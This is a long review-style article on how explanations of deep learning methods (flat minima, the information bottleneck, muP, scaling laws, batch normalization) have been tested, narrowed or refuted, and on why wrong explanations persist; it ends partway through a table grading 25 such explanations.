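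This is a harsh standard, since one odd combination of settings can make an otherwise useful measure fail. Dziugaite and colleagues use it to find where each measure fails. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, those based on the size of the weights did best for changes in learning rate, and all of them did poorly for changes in width and depth. These measures are refuted as general explanations of why networks do well on new data, though some may still hold in a narrower range of settings. *Position* (2025) likewise calls many generalization measures for deep learning fragile.

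### Flat minima

The idea behind the best-scoring measure is that networks do well on new data when training ends in a flat minimum, where the loss stays low if the weights change a little. It goes back to the 1990s, when researchers argued that a network at a flat minimum is simpler because its weights can be described with fewer digits. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) credits Keskar and colleagues with reviving the idea in 2017, when they found that large batches led to sharper minima and higher test errors. Bjorck and colleagues relied on it to explain why high learning rates improve accuracy.

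Dinh and colleagues showed the same year that one can make a minimum as sharp as one likes without changing what the network does. Take a network with two weights that outputs w₁w₂x for positive inputs x. With one training example, an input of 1 and a target of 1, the loss is

L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)²

At any minimum, w₁w₂ is 1 and the sharpness is w₁² + w₂². The sharpness is 2 when both weights are 1 and about 100 when they are 10 and 0.1, but the two networks give the same output for every input, so they have the same test error. Dziugaite and colleagues describe a similar defect in bounds based on the size of the weights. Doubling all the weights of a linear classifier changes the bound but none of the predictions.

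The example shows that sharp minima don't always do worse. Among the minima that training reaches, flat ones may still do better, since SGD may never reach a network with such lopsided weights. Measuring sharpness relative to the size of each weight also removes the problem in the example, and a measure of this kind ranked first in Jiang and colleagues' comparison.

In 2023, Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adjusted measures of sharpness on larger networks, including Transformers. According to *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025), they found no notable link between low sharpness and good results on new data, and in several cases the sharper minima did better. They found that sharpness depended more on training settings such as the learning rate. This fits the finding that full-batch training holds sharpness near 2 divided by the learning rate. A change in the learning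 rate can therefore alter both sharpness and test error without one causing the other.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a 2021 method that looks for flat minima, improves accuracy on standard image datasets. But in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) found that networks trained with SAM, weight decay or altered copies of the images often ended in sharper minima than networks trained without them, and could still do better on new data. So SAM may be another method that works for a different reason from the one that inspired it. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams suggest that the sharpness of a good solution depends on the function being learned. In their artificial examples, a tighter boundary between two classes meant a sharper minimum even when the network made no errors.

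The flat-minimum explanation has held up only in a narrower form. Flatness correlates with good results when certain settings vary, such as the batch size, but not in general. The definition of flatness has also kept changing, and *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) stresses how much depends on it. Papers even disagree about what Jiang and colleagues found. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima* cites them as showing that sharpness has the highest correlation with generalization, while *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* cites them as finding little correlation.

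### The information bottleneck

In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby proposed that deep networks succeed by forgetting. Write X for the input, Y for the correct label and T for the outputs of a layer. The mutual information I(X;T) is the number of bits that T reveals about X. On their account, training pushes each layer towards minimizing

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

so that it keeps what it needs to predict the label and discards the rest. The number β sets how much the label counts.

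Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained a small network and tracked how much information its layers held about the input and the label. At first, both quantities rose. Then, over a longer phase, information about the input fell. They attributed this compression to the noise of SGD and credited the compression with the network's good results on new data.

In 2018, Andrew Saxe and colleagues tested the theory that SGD's noise causes a compression phase in training, which helps networks do well on new data. When they replaced the network's S-shaped tanh function with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone, the compression phase generally disappeared, but the networks still did well on new data. The tanh network compressed even in full-batch training, which has no SGD noise. They also found networks that compressed and did badly on new data.

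The compression came largely from how Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured information. To estimate I(X;T), they sorted each unit's outputs into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. Suppose a unit receives four equally likely inputs, −2, −1, 1 and 2. With a weight of 0.5, tanh gives about −0.76, −0.46, 0.46 and 0.76, which fall into four different bins, so the estimate is 2 bits. If training raises the weight to 3, the outputs are all within 0.005 of −1 or 1 and fall into two bins, so the estimate drops to 1 bit. No information has been lost, since the four exact outputs still differ. ReLU has no upper limit, so large positive outputs do not crowd together in the same way.

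Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that Saxe and colleagues had measured the information badly and that ReLU networks do compress. In 2019, Ivan Chelombiev and colleagues partly supported this reply. They used bins that adapt to the outputs and saw compression without a saturating function like tanh. However, the amount of compression varied a lot between runs, and only compression in the last layer was correlated with better results on new data. Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the true I(X;T) cannot reveal compression in a network without internal noise, and that the binned estimate instead measures clustering, the tendency of examples from the same class to end up close together.

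The causal claims are refuted, because compression can occur without SGD's noise and networks can do well on new data without compression. The clustering that the estimates detected is real, but it is a different and more modest finding.

### Contrastive learning and mutual information

Contrastive learning trains a network to match two altered versions of the same image, such as two different crops, among versions of other images. A simple classifier can often recognise objects using the features the network learns.

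The early explanation also relied on mutual information. Aaron van den Oord and colleagues proved in 2018 that if the network has to pick the right match from K candidates and its average loss is L, then

I(first version; second version) ≥ log K − L

Lowering the loss therefore raises a lower limit on the information that the features of the two versions share. Random guessing gives a loss of log K, which makes this limit zero. Many researchers concluded that contrastive learning works because it maximizes the shared information.

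Michael Tschannen and colleagues tested that explanation in a 2020 paper. They used networks whose steps are all reversible, so the features always contain everything in the input and the mutual information cannot change during training. The features still became more useful to a simple classifier, so better features do not require more information. They could also train a reversible network to make its features less useful, which shows that keeping all the information does not guarantee good features.

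The experiments also varied the function that scores how well two sets of features match. More flexible scoring functions gave tighter estimates of the mutual information but could lead to worse features, the opposite of what should happen if mutual information explained the quality of the features. The experiments used small images, but the argument from reversible networks does not depend on image size.

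Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola offered the best-known replacement the same year. They proved that, as the number of candidates grows, the contrastive loss rewards placing features of the same image close together (alignment) and spreading features of different images evenly over a sphere (uniformity). They then trained networks directly on these two properties and got features as good as or better than those from the contrastive loss. Their explanation could have failed this test, as the mutual information explanation had failed a comparable one.

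The newer account is also incomplete. Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues reported in 2022 that different kinds of network can reach the same contrastive loss but produce features of very different quality, so the loss alone cannot fully explain the results. Tschannen and colleagues had already argued that the design of the network matters.

The claim that contrastive learning works by maximizing mutual information has been refuted, although the inequality behind it still holds. Part of the idea may survive in a weaker form. Yonglong Tian and colleagues found in 2020 that features were best when the two versions of an image shared a moderate amount of information, since sharing too much lets the network match them by irrelevant details.

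## Have theories that predicted results in advance done better?

Researchers devised most of the theories above to explain results they already had, and later tests narrowed or refuted many of them. That record means little without a comparison, because theories that predict results in advance might fail just as often. Good comparison cases are scarce. The best one concerns how to choose the learning rate for a very large network, an expensive practical problem.

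### A learning rate that carries over to larger networks

Developers usually choose hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate, by trying many values, but this takes too much compute for the largest models. Tuning a small model and copying its settings takes less compute but is unreliable, because the best values change with model size. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained simple networks on CIFAR-10's small images and found that the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten as the width (the number of units in each hidden layer) went from 256 to 8,192.

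A tiny linear network shows why. It has one input x, one output and n hidden units, each with an incoming weight uᵢ and an outgoing weight vᵢ:

f(x) = (Σ uᵢvᵢ) x

In the standard setup, the incoming weights start at a size of about 1 and the outgoing ones at about 1/√n. The gradient for each vᵢ is proportional to uᵢ, and the other way round. One step of gradient descent therefore changes vᵢ to vᵢ + θuᵢ and uᵢ to uᵢ + θvᵢ, where θ depends on the learning rate and the error. The sum in brackets becomes

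Σ uᵢvᵢ + θ Σ uᵢ² + θ Σ vᵢ² + θ² Σ uᵢvᵢ

Here Σ uᵢ² is about n and Σ vᵢ² is about 1. With θ = 0.01, one step changes the sum by about 1 if there are 100 hidden units and by about 100 if there are 10,000, so a learning rate that works for the narrow network is too large for the wide one.

Dividing the learning rate by n would steady the output, but the incoming weights would then contribute only about θ/n to the change, so the first layer of a wide network would hardly train. The maximal update parameterization, or muP, scales each layer separately. In this example, it starts the outgoing weights at about 1/n, divides their learning rate by n and multiplies the learning rate of the incoming weights by n. Both middle terms are then about θ at any width. Under muP with Adam, doubling the width halves the learning rate of the hidden and output layers and leaves the input layer's learning rate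 unchanged.

Under muP, training approaches a limit as width goes to infinity, so the best learning rate should stabilize as networks get wider. According to Microsoft's *µTransfer*, the rule came from an earlier theoretical paper on infinitely wide networks, and the tuning experiments followed. Those experiments could easily have contradicted the prediction.

Yang and colleagues tried 256 combinations of settings on a language model with 13 million weights and copied the best to BERT-large, which has 350 million. The search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. With the copied settings, BERT-large reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned published version. Copying the settings without muP made training diverge. They then tuned a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights using a model 168 times smaller, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as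 training the large model. The tuned GPT-3 model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings. They acknowledge that this comparison is flawed, because the rerun used less precise arithmetic and, by mistake, a different form of attention.

Yang and colleagues made a fairer comparison in a translation experiment, where they gave both approaches the same computing budget and repeated each search 25 times. The median translation score was 35.33 with muP and 35.00 when they tuned the full model directly. The difference was larger among the weaker searches, with a 25th percentile of 35.27 with muP and 33.62 with direct tuning.

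The theory describes infinitely wide networks and does not give the width at which a real network is close enough to that limit. Yang and colleagues found by experiment that a width of 256 is usually enough. They also call their success a theoretical puzzle, because the best learning rate stops changing at a much smaller width than the loss does, and they could not explain why. The method depends on this difference, since the small model must share the large model's best learning rate, but the large model must have a clearly lower loss to be worth training. Only experiments support transfer to deeper networks, other batch sizes and longer training, and the best amounts of dropout and weight decay do not transfer.

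They also argued, wrongly, that muP should be the only parameterization that allows transfer across widths. In 2024, Katie Everett and colleagues trained tens of thousands of models, with up to 27 billion weights, and found that every parameterization they tried allowed transfer if each layer had a suitable learning rate. With such learning rates, the standard parameterization did better than muP.

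*Quick Paper Review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a related objection, that people can find such rules by experiment or from simple toy models. The linear network above is one such model, and it comes from Yang and colleagues' own paper. The main prediction of muP has been confirmed, but this supports simple reasoning about the size of updates more than it supports the elaborate mathematics of infinite networks.

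### Predicting the path of gradient descent

The researchers who named the edge of stability in 2021 could not explain why the sharpness levels off near 2/η, where η is the learning rate, while the weights swing back and forth. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) used an explanation of this behavior to make numerical predictions.

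The explanation, which Damian and others had published a year earlier, is that the swings themselves push the sharpness down. An invented loss with two weights, x and s, shows how:

L = ½sx² − cs

The curvature in the x direction is s, and c is a small positive constant. The slope with respect to s is ½x² − c, so s rises while x is near zero. Once s exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate, x swings increasingly widely until ½x² is larger than c, and s falls again. The rises and falls cancel over a full cycle, so the average of x² must be 2c, which gives the average size of the swings without following each one.

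A central flow applies the same reasoning to a real network. It is a smooth curve meant to match the average path of the weights. When one direction is unstable, its equation is

dw/dt = −η [∇L + ½σ²∇S]

σ² = −2(∇S · ∇L) / ‖∇S‖²

where S is the sharpness and σ² is the average squared swing. This value of σ² is the only one that holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η. In the invented example it equals 2c, as it should. While the sharpness is below the limit, σ² is zero and the weights simply follow the gradient.

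The flow also gives the smoothed training loss, which is the loss on the curve plus σ²/η. If η is 0.1 and c is 0.005, the curvature stays near 20, the average squared swing is 0.01 and the swings add 0.1 to the loss. The loss on the curve never rises, which explains how training can make steady progress while the measured loss jumps up and down.

Cohen and colleagues ran gradient descent and its central flow from the same starting weights. They used six kinds of network, including Transformers, on a small set of images and an artificial sorting task. Gradient descent's weights generally stayed close to the flow, and much closer to it than to the usual approximation, which ignores their swings. In one image Transformer, the flow correctly gave the size of the swings in three unstable directions at once, although the individual swings looked erratic.

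Only part of this is prediction. The derivation assumes the plateau at 2/η because experiments had already shown it. But Cohen and colleagues did not fit the path, the size of the swings or the loss curve to the data, and any of these predictions could have been wrong.

The theory is confirmed only for small, smooth networks in full-batch training. Its derivation is informal and doesn't cover momentum. The flow becomes less accurate at high learning rates and in networks with non-smooth activation functions such as ReLU. It also tends to be less accurate with cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, than with squared error. Computing the flow is practical only for small networks on small datasets, so nobody can use it to forecast an expensive training run. The theory also doesn't explain why the sharpness rises.

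### Forecasts without an explanation

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the losses of small models and use to forecast those of larger ones. It doesn't require any theory of why the loss falls. In 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues reported that a language model's loss falls as a power of its number of weights, N, provided that data and computation are plentiful:

L(N) ∝ N^(−0.076)

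By this formula, ten times as many weights cut the loss by about 16%. They also calculated how to spend a larger computing budget, C. The number of weights should grow as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the analysis and got exponents of about 0.5 for both, which leads to very different models:

| Increase in computation | Weights, 2020 rule | Data, 2020 rule | Weights and data, 2022 rule |
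|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times each |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 32 times each |

The new rule implied that the largest models of the time were too big for their data. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on more than four times as much text as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. Both took about the same amount of computation to train, and Chinchilla did better on most tasks. This result refuted the 2020 exponents for dividing a computation budget between model size and data, although the loss still follows a smooth curve.

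Hoffmann and colleagues explained the error after the fact, saying that the 2020 team had not matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. In 2024, Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result and found that matching the schedule was not essential. They traced the discrepancy to other causes, including computation in the last layer that the 2020 team had not counted.

Scaling laws have produced some of the best advance predictions in the field. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI described how, shortly after training began, it forecast the model's final loss on the company's own code using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still recommends loss for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the main stage in which it learns to predict text. Such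 a forecast doesn't include later gains from reinforcement learning.

Forecasts over time are less reliable, because a scaling law assumes a fixed training recipe. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026, gave the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a post for the evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Under a power law, the yearly drop should instead slowly get smaller, because the loss shrinks by the same percentage every year if computation grows by the same factor every year.

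The acceleration doesn't refute scaling laws, since the training recipe or the growth in computation may have changed. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up, putting two years of research into one model at about the time of the acceleration. The post offers this as the hypothesis to beat, not as a certainty.

Changes in the recipe can be large enough to matter. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At their largest budget, better data made training 12.0 times more efficient and better model recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient, as measured by scores on fairly easy benchmarks. A curve fitted in 2019 could not have included either gain.

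### A design that outlived its theory

A theory can also come first, lead to a good design and still be wrong about why the design works. State-space models read a sequence step by step and keep a running summary of it, h, which changes according to

dh/dt = Ah + Bx

where x is the input. In 2020, Albert Gu, Tri Dao and colleagues derived matrices A and B for which the summary holds the coefficients of the polynomial that best fits the whole input so far. They called the framework HiPPO. It seemed to work extremely well. When a model read handwritten digits one pixel at a time, starting from the HiPPO matrix instead of a random one raised its accuracy from 60% to 98%. Gu's next model, S4, used the same matrix and set records on very long sequences.

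But the proof for this matrix requires dividing the right-hand side of the equation by the time t, so that the summary changes more slowly as the sequence gets longer. S4 left that factor out, so the theory that had produced the matrix did not cover its use in S4. In 2022, Gu and colleagues acknowledged that the matrix had no known mathematical interpretation in S4 and supplied one after the fact, in which the memory of old inputs fades exponentially.

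Simpler designs soon did about as well. In 2023, Antonio Orvieto and colleagues matched models like S4 on tests with long sequences, using a network whose summary started from random values not derived from polynomials. The network mainly needed suitable scaling and parts of the summary that fade slowly. A part multiplied by 0.999 at every step keeps 37% of an input after 1,000 steps, while one multiplied by 0.9 keeps practically nothing. The polynomial theory is still correct for the equation it describes, but scaling and slow fading have replaced it as the explanation for S4's success.

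### Learning mechanics and its critics

Simon and colleagues argue that muP, scaling laws and the edge of stability belong to an emerging science they call "learning mechanics". Just as physicists can describe a gas without following every molecule, learning mechanics would predict coarse quantities such as the loss or the sharpness. It would aim for accurate predictions of typical behaviour rather than worst-case guarantees, and its practitioners would state openly where it fails. This would avoid the weakness of many theorems about Adam and generalization, which are true but too far from practice to explain it. Jeremy Cohen co-wrote both this paper and the one on central flows, so the advocates are partly judging their own work.

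*Quick Paper Review* replies that the field has mostly "retrodicted" phenomena, meaning that it has derived results people had already observed. The review accepts muP as the notable exception. Its author reports hearing from engineers that academic theories of this kind have not helped them with large language models, though this evidence is anecdotal. The review also objects that learning mechanics does not try to discover what algorithm a particular network has learned.

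One commenter drew a more hopeful conclusion from the theory's failure to connect with the largest models: the missing complexity must lie in the data. The reviewer replied that the 2016 experiments with random labels had already shown that a theory of generalization must take into account what the network is trained to learn. The reviewer considers toy models of how networks store features more productive than all of deep learning theory, because at least one leading laboratory uses techniques derived from them.

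It is fair to criticize much of this work for explaining results that were already known, but that criticism is too harsh on central flows. A central flow has no adjustable constants, so it can't be altered to fit a known loss curve in the way that a verbal explanation usually can be altered to fit a known result.

### How far the comparison favours prediction

In these few cases, theories that made numerical predictions did well on the quantities they predicted. Their claims were also narrower, and a narrow claim is easier to get right. The original explanation of batch normalization was meant to show why a whole method works, whereas muP only has to give the right learning rate. The sample is also biased, because a scaling rule that failed to transfer would probably never have become famous.

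Some explanations that came after the fact have passed equally hard tests. The formulas for dropout's penalty and noise could replace dropout itself in a language model. Online RLHF lost most of its advantage on two-word summaries, as one explanation of that advantage implied. The HiPPO theory came before its method but still failed to explain it. The comparison gives much more reason to trust a theory because it passed a test it could have failed than because it came first.

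## Why do wrong explanations win acceptance and outlive their refutation?

The explanation that batch normalization works by reducing internal covariate shift won acceptance without a serious test. Santurkar and colleagues showed in 2018 that it was wrong, yet textbooks and tutorials were still giving it in 2026. Researchers who have tried to explain its acceptance and persistence mostly blame the way the field reviews papers and rewards authors, though much of their evidence is anecdotal.

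### How speculation passes for explanation

Lipton and Steinhardt's *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* describes four bad habits. Researchers present speculation as explanation, fail to find out which of their changes produced an improvement, use mathematics to impress, and choose technical terms that suggest more than the work has shown.

"Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" uses internal covariate shift as its main example of speculation. Ioffe and Szegedy presented the idea as technical fact but never specified how to measure the change in a distribution. Other papers then repeated it as fact, and one called it "well-known" that the shift makes deep networks hard to train. The name also caused confusion, because in statistics "covariate shift" means a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between inputs and labels unchanged. By 2018, a Google Scholar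 search for the phrase listed Ioffe and Szegedy's batch normalization paper first.

Researchers who change several things at once can easily credit the wrong one for an improvement. Melis and colleagues retested a series of improvements attributed to new network designs and found that better tuning was responsible. With proper tuning, the LSTM, a design hardly modified since 1997, beat the newer ones.

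Lipton and Steinhardt's criticism of unnecessary mathematics draws partly on their own experience. When Lipton was a doctoral student, an experienced colleague advised adding more equations to a paper because they convince reviewers, though the colleague did not think this was good practice. Steinhardt admits including a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" that had little to do with the paper's algorithm but might have made the paper look deep. They also cite Adam's convergence proof, which was faulty and perhaps unnecessary, since the theorem was about convex problems and the paper was about training neural networks.

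By 1995, Leo Breiman, who later attacked the margin explanation of AdaBoost, had refereed papers for NIPS and noticed the same taste for mathematics growing there. He argued that machine learning did not depend on theory. He thought even a generous list of useful theories would be very short, possibly because complex data are hard to describe with a model simple enough to analyse.

Lipton and Steinhardt suggest several causes, which they call speculation. Strong results can make authors and reviewers lenient about weak arguments. The field has grown so fast that experienced reviewers are scarce, and a spurious theorem is more likely to fool an inexperienced one. Conferences typically review each paper in a single round, so a reviewer who rejects a paper over a bad explanation can't be sure the authors will fix it before submitting the paper elsewhere. Journalists and investors also reward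 exciting language. To protect junior researchers, Lipton and Steinhardt took most of their examples from their own papers and those of well-established people, so the examples show that good researchers have these habits but not how common the habits are.

A method can also succeed with no explanation at all. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, changed one of the two main parts of each Transformer layer. The new version multiplies its input x by two weight matrices, passes one of the results through a nonlinear function called Swish, and multiplies the two results together element by element before a final matrix:

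output = (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂

With the same number of weights, this version, called SwiGLU, lowered perplexity on held-out text from about 5.35 to 5.13. Shazeer offered no reason for the improvement and attributed it to "divine benevolence". Llama and many other language models have still used SwiGLU since.

### Textbooks and tutorials in 2026

*Deep Learning for Physicists*, a tutorial from November 2026, says that batch normalization and layer normalization solve the problem of internal covariate shift. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that without batch normalization the later layers are "constantly chasing a moving target". *Building a Neural Network from Scratch* (2026) garbles the explanation, saying that the method reduces "the covariance shift". *End-to-End Deep Learning in Wireless Communication Systems* (2026) adds that batch normalization's effectiveness at reducing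 the shift is "directly proportional to the batch size". That is hard to reconcile with the 2018 measurements, in which normalized networks often had more shift than unnormalized ones.

Other authors cite the 2018 experiments without treating them as a refutation. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) says Santurkar and colleagues established "additional benefits" of batch normalization, beyond more stable distributions. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* reports that Santurkar and colleagues preferred the smoothness account, but calls the old and new views complementary. Yet in those experiments, normalized networks still trained well when noise made their layers' inputs unstable, so stability was not a benefit alongside smoothness.

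The original paper's title, *Batch Normalization: Accelerating Deep Network Training by Reducing Internal Covariate Shift*, probably helps the explanation survive, because everyone who cites the paper also repeats the claim. Several of the texts that repeat it introduce neural networks to people in other fields, and their writers need a sentence on why normalization helps. The 2015 explanation fits in one sentence and is easy to picture, whereas an accurate answer would have to cover learning rates, scale invariance and the depth of the network.

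It is unclear how often this happens. There seems to be no published count of papers since 2018 that give internal covariate shift as the reason, and a few examples can show only that some papers still do.

### A mistake that costs its users nothing

Batch normalization speeds up training just as much for someone who believes it "reduces internal covariate shift" as for someone who knows that explanation is wrong. The wireless tutorial recommends layer normalization over batch normalization when batches are small or the data come in sequences. This advice is sound, and an engineer who follows it will not discover that the reason given for normalizing was wrong.

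False claims about performance are easier to catch than false explanations, because anyone with the code can try the method and drop it if it fails. An explanation is tested only when somebody relies on it. Lipton and Steinhardt recommend that authors ask whether they would use an explanation to make predictions or to get a system working. Most users of batch normalization never need an explanation of it for either purpose. Monte Carlo dropout is an exception, because its users rely on the Bayesian explanation of dropout.

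Researchers who design new methods around a false explanation end up with failed experiments. But an experiment can fail for many reasons, and people seldom publish the failures, so researchers may not suspect the explanation.

### Little reward for corrections

In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that the field also lacks a good way to correct published mistakes. Its largest conferences generally have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper after acceptance, and no system for attaching corrections. Reviewers are unpaid and have a few weeks to find problems that may take much longer to prove. They also have more papers to review: NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, about a tenfold increase in less than a decade.

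Writing a correction also does little for a researcher's career. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who found that the inventors of a new optimizer had compared it with a badly tuned baseline. The researcher thought the field would not value a paper about this finding and never documented it outside Twitter.

Another of their cases affects the study of RLHF. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a formula for the KL divergence that best-of-n sampling produces:

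KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Later work on reward model overoptimization relied on the formula, which turned out to be an upper limit and not an equality. Suppose a model gives one of two answers with equal probability. Keeping the better answer cannot produce a divergence above log 2, or about 0.69, however many answers the model samples, but the formula gives 5.91 for 1,000 samples. The error is small if the model almost never repeats an answer, as with long texts, so it may not have mattered much. But Schaeffer and colleagues knew of nobody who had gone back to the original studies to check.

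They acknowledge relying partly on anecdotes, because few studies have looked at what happens to critiques after publication. In one of the few figures they give, a critique of a famous paper on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a network) had 2% as many citations as the paper itself. This is weak evidence of neglect, since a paper that introduces an idea usually collects far more citations than a comment on it.

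NeurIPS announced in its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* that it would try out an official track for such studies in 2026. This should help with results that nobody can repeat. But a false explanation can accompany repeatable results, which is why Schaeffer and colleagues wanted a track for refutations in general. Even that might not have been enough to end support for the old account of batch normalization, since Santurkar and colleagues published their refutation at NeurIPS itself, and some researchers who still defend the old account cite that refutation.

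### In defence of loose explanations

Ioffe and Szegedy arrived at batch normalization by trying to reduce internal covariate shift. If they had waited until they could define and test that idea, the field might have gone longer without one of its most useful methods. In the alchemy dispute, LeCun made the related point that inventing methods and tricks is a goal in its own right, alongside understanding.

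Lipton and Steinhardt take seriously the objection that stricter standards would slow research. Some readers of their drafts compared research to SGD, which makes faster progress than full-batch training even though each step is noisier. The 2012 ImageNet paper that made deep networks famous introduced several techniques without testing them separately, and some later proved unnecessary. But the results were so important, and the experiments took so much computation, that waiting for those tests might not have been worth it. Lipton and Steinhardt reply that many of their standards would require only a few days of extra experiments and more careful writing, and that an author who cannot meet them should publish the idea anyway.

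Labelling speculation takes little effort. "Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" praises the dropout paper for putting its comparison with sexual reproduction in a section called "Motivation", where no reader would mistake it for a finding. Such a label prevents most of the harm to people who read the original paper, and the idea can still inspire others. It helps less when people learn the explanation from a tutorial, because the tutorial's writer may leave the label out.

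### When proofs become cheap

Until recently, a proof was at least evidence that somebody had worked hard on a problem. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, accept that AI can now solve major problems but insist that doing so is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. They warn that producing true-or-false statements ever faster could harm the development of new ideas. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians already accept proofs too long for any one person to absorb, and Nguyen expects them to interpret AI's proofs together in the same way.

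AI is already adding to the theory of machine learning. In *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization*, Kerger (2026) proved that minimizing a convex function of d variables from its values alone can take nearly d² evaluations, and credits the solution to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. *Peppy* (2026) lists four more AI-assisted optimization results from that year. In one, Ma and Chen proved that no choice of step sizes made in advance can make gradient descent as fast as Nesterov's accelerated version. Ye and Liu then used AI to help strengthen that bound. *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (2026) gives two proofs of its main theorem, to which AI contributed heavily, and two other groups proved the same theorem at about the same time.

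Dereziński and Dong (2026), in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm*, describe in detail how they got such a proof. The algorithm, which Stefan Kaczmarz published in 1937, solves a set of linear equations by picking one at a time and moving to the nearest point that satisfies it. For example, if it is at (0, 0) and picks x₁ + x₂ = 2, it moves to (1, 1). If it picks equations at random, the average of all the points it visits reaches an error of ε in about 1/ε steps. In practice people use the last point, for which the best guarantee was about 1/ε^(4/3) steps. For an error of 0.001, that is 10,000 steps instead of 1,000, leaving out constants.

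Gemini answered that the last point is just as fast, using an argument from a branch of mathematics that Dereziński and Dong did not know. They found the jargon confusing, and the argument relied on "Theorem 4.1" of a paper that contains no Theorem 4.1. It resembled the mathematics that Lipton and Steinhardt criticize as used to impress, but it contained a good idea. Dereziński and Dong gave that idea to ChatGPT, which produced an elementary proof that they verified. The new theorem is a post hoc guarantee that fits what people actually do, because it explains why a practice that worked for decades did not need averaging.

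Computers can also check proofs. Kerger's proof has a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, and *ProofLoom* (2026) presents AI agents that translate published proofs about stochastic optimization into Lean. Such a check would have caught the error in Adam's original proof, but it would also have accepted AdaGrad's guarantee, which is correct but explains little about training neural networks. Lean can verify that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but checking whether a real network satisfies those assumptions requires measurements.

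AI may also reduce the work those measurements take. *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (2026) began with a failed attempt to prove that if the loss over all possible data has no bad local minima, the loss on a finite sample has none either. The researchers then conjectured the opposite, but could not settle it and did not publish. In August 2026 they asked ChatGPT to test the conjecture numerically, and the experiments convinced them it was true before they started on the proof. Researchers could use AI in the same way to test a claim about a mechanism before publishing it, though they have little reason to if a plausible story satisfies reviewers.

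## How far can the record be used to judge the next explanation?

The table below grades 25 post hoc explanations. For a guarantee, the grade applies only to the theorem, not to any claim that it explains why the method works.

| Kind | Method | Claim | Year | Decisive test | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Batch normalization | Reduces internal covariate shift | 2015 | Training stayed fast when noise restored the shift | Refuted |
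| Mechanism | Batch normalization | Smooths the loss landscape | 2018 | Sharpness rose to the same level with and without it | Narrowed |
| Mechanism | Batch normalization | Allows larger learning rates | 2018 | It also helped at equal learning rates | Narrowed |
| Mechanism | Dropout | Prevents co-adaptation | 2012 | None, for lack of a definition | Too vague to test |
| Mechanism | Dropout | Reduces overfitting | 2012 | No benefit in single-pass training | Confirmed |
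| Mechanism | Adam | Copes with heavy-tailed noise | 2019 | Its lead over SGD persisted in full-batch training | Refuted |
| Mechanism | Adam | Learns rare words faster | 2024 | Its lead nearly vanished with small batches | Narrowed |
| Mechanism | Adam | Suits blocks of weights that differ | 2024 | Its lead nearly vanished with small batches | Narrowed |
| Mechanism | Online RLHF | Judging is simpler than writing | 2025 | Little advantage on two-word summaries | Confirmed |
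| Mechanism | AdaBoost | Enlarges margins | 1998 | Larger margins with the same trees seldom helped | Narrowed |
| Mechanism | Large networks | Belong to a class too simple to fit random labels | Before 2016 | They fitted random labels | Refuted |
| Mechanism | Large networks | Score low on some measure of complexity | Before 2020 | All 24 measures failed for some kind of change | Refuted |
| Mechanism | Large networks | End in flat minima | 1990s | Sharper minima sometimes did better | Narrowed |
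| Mechanism | Large networks | Compress their inputs | 2017 | Networks did well without compression | Refuted |
| Mechanism | Contrastive learning | Maximizes mutual information | 2018 | Features improved while information stayed constant | Refuted |
| Mechanism | Contrastive learning | Aligns and spreads out features | 2020 | Equal losses gave unequal features | Narrowed |
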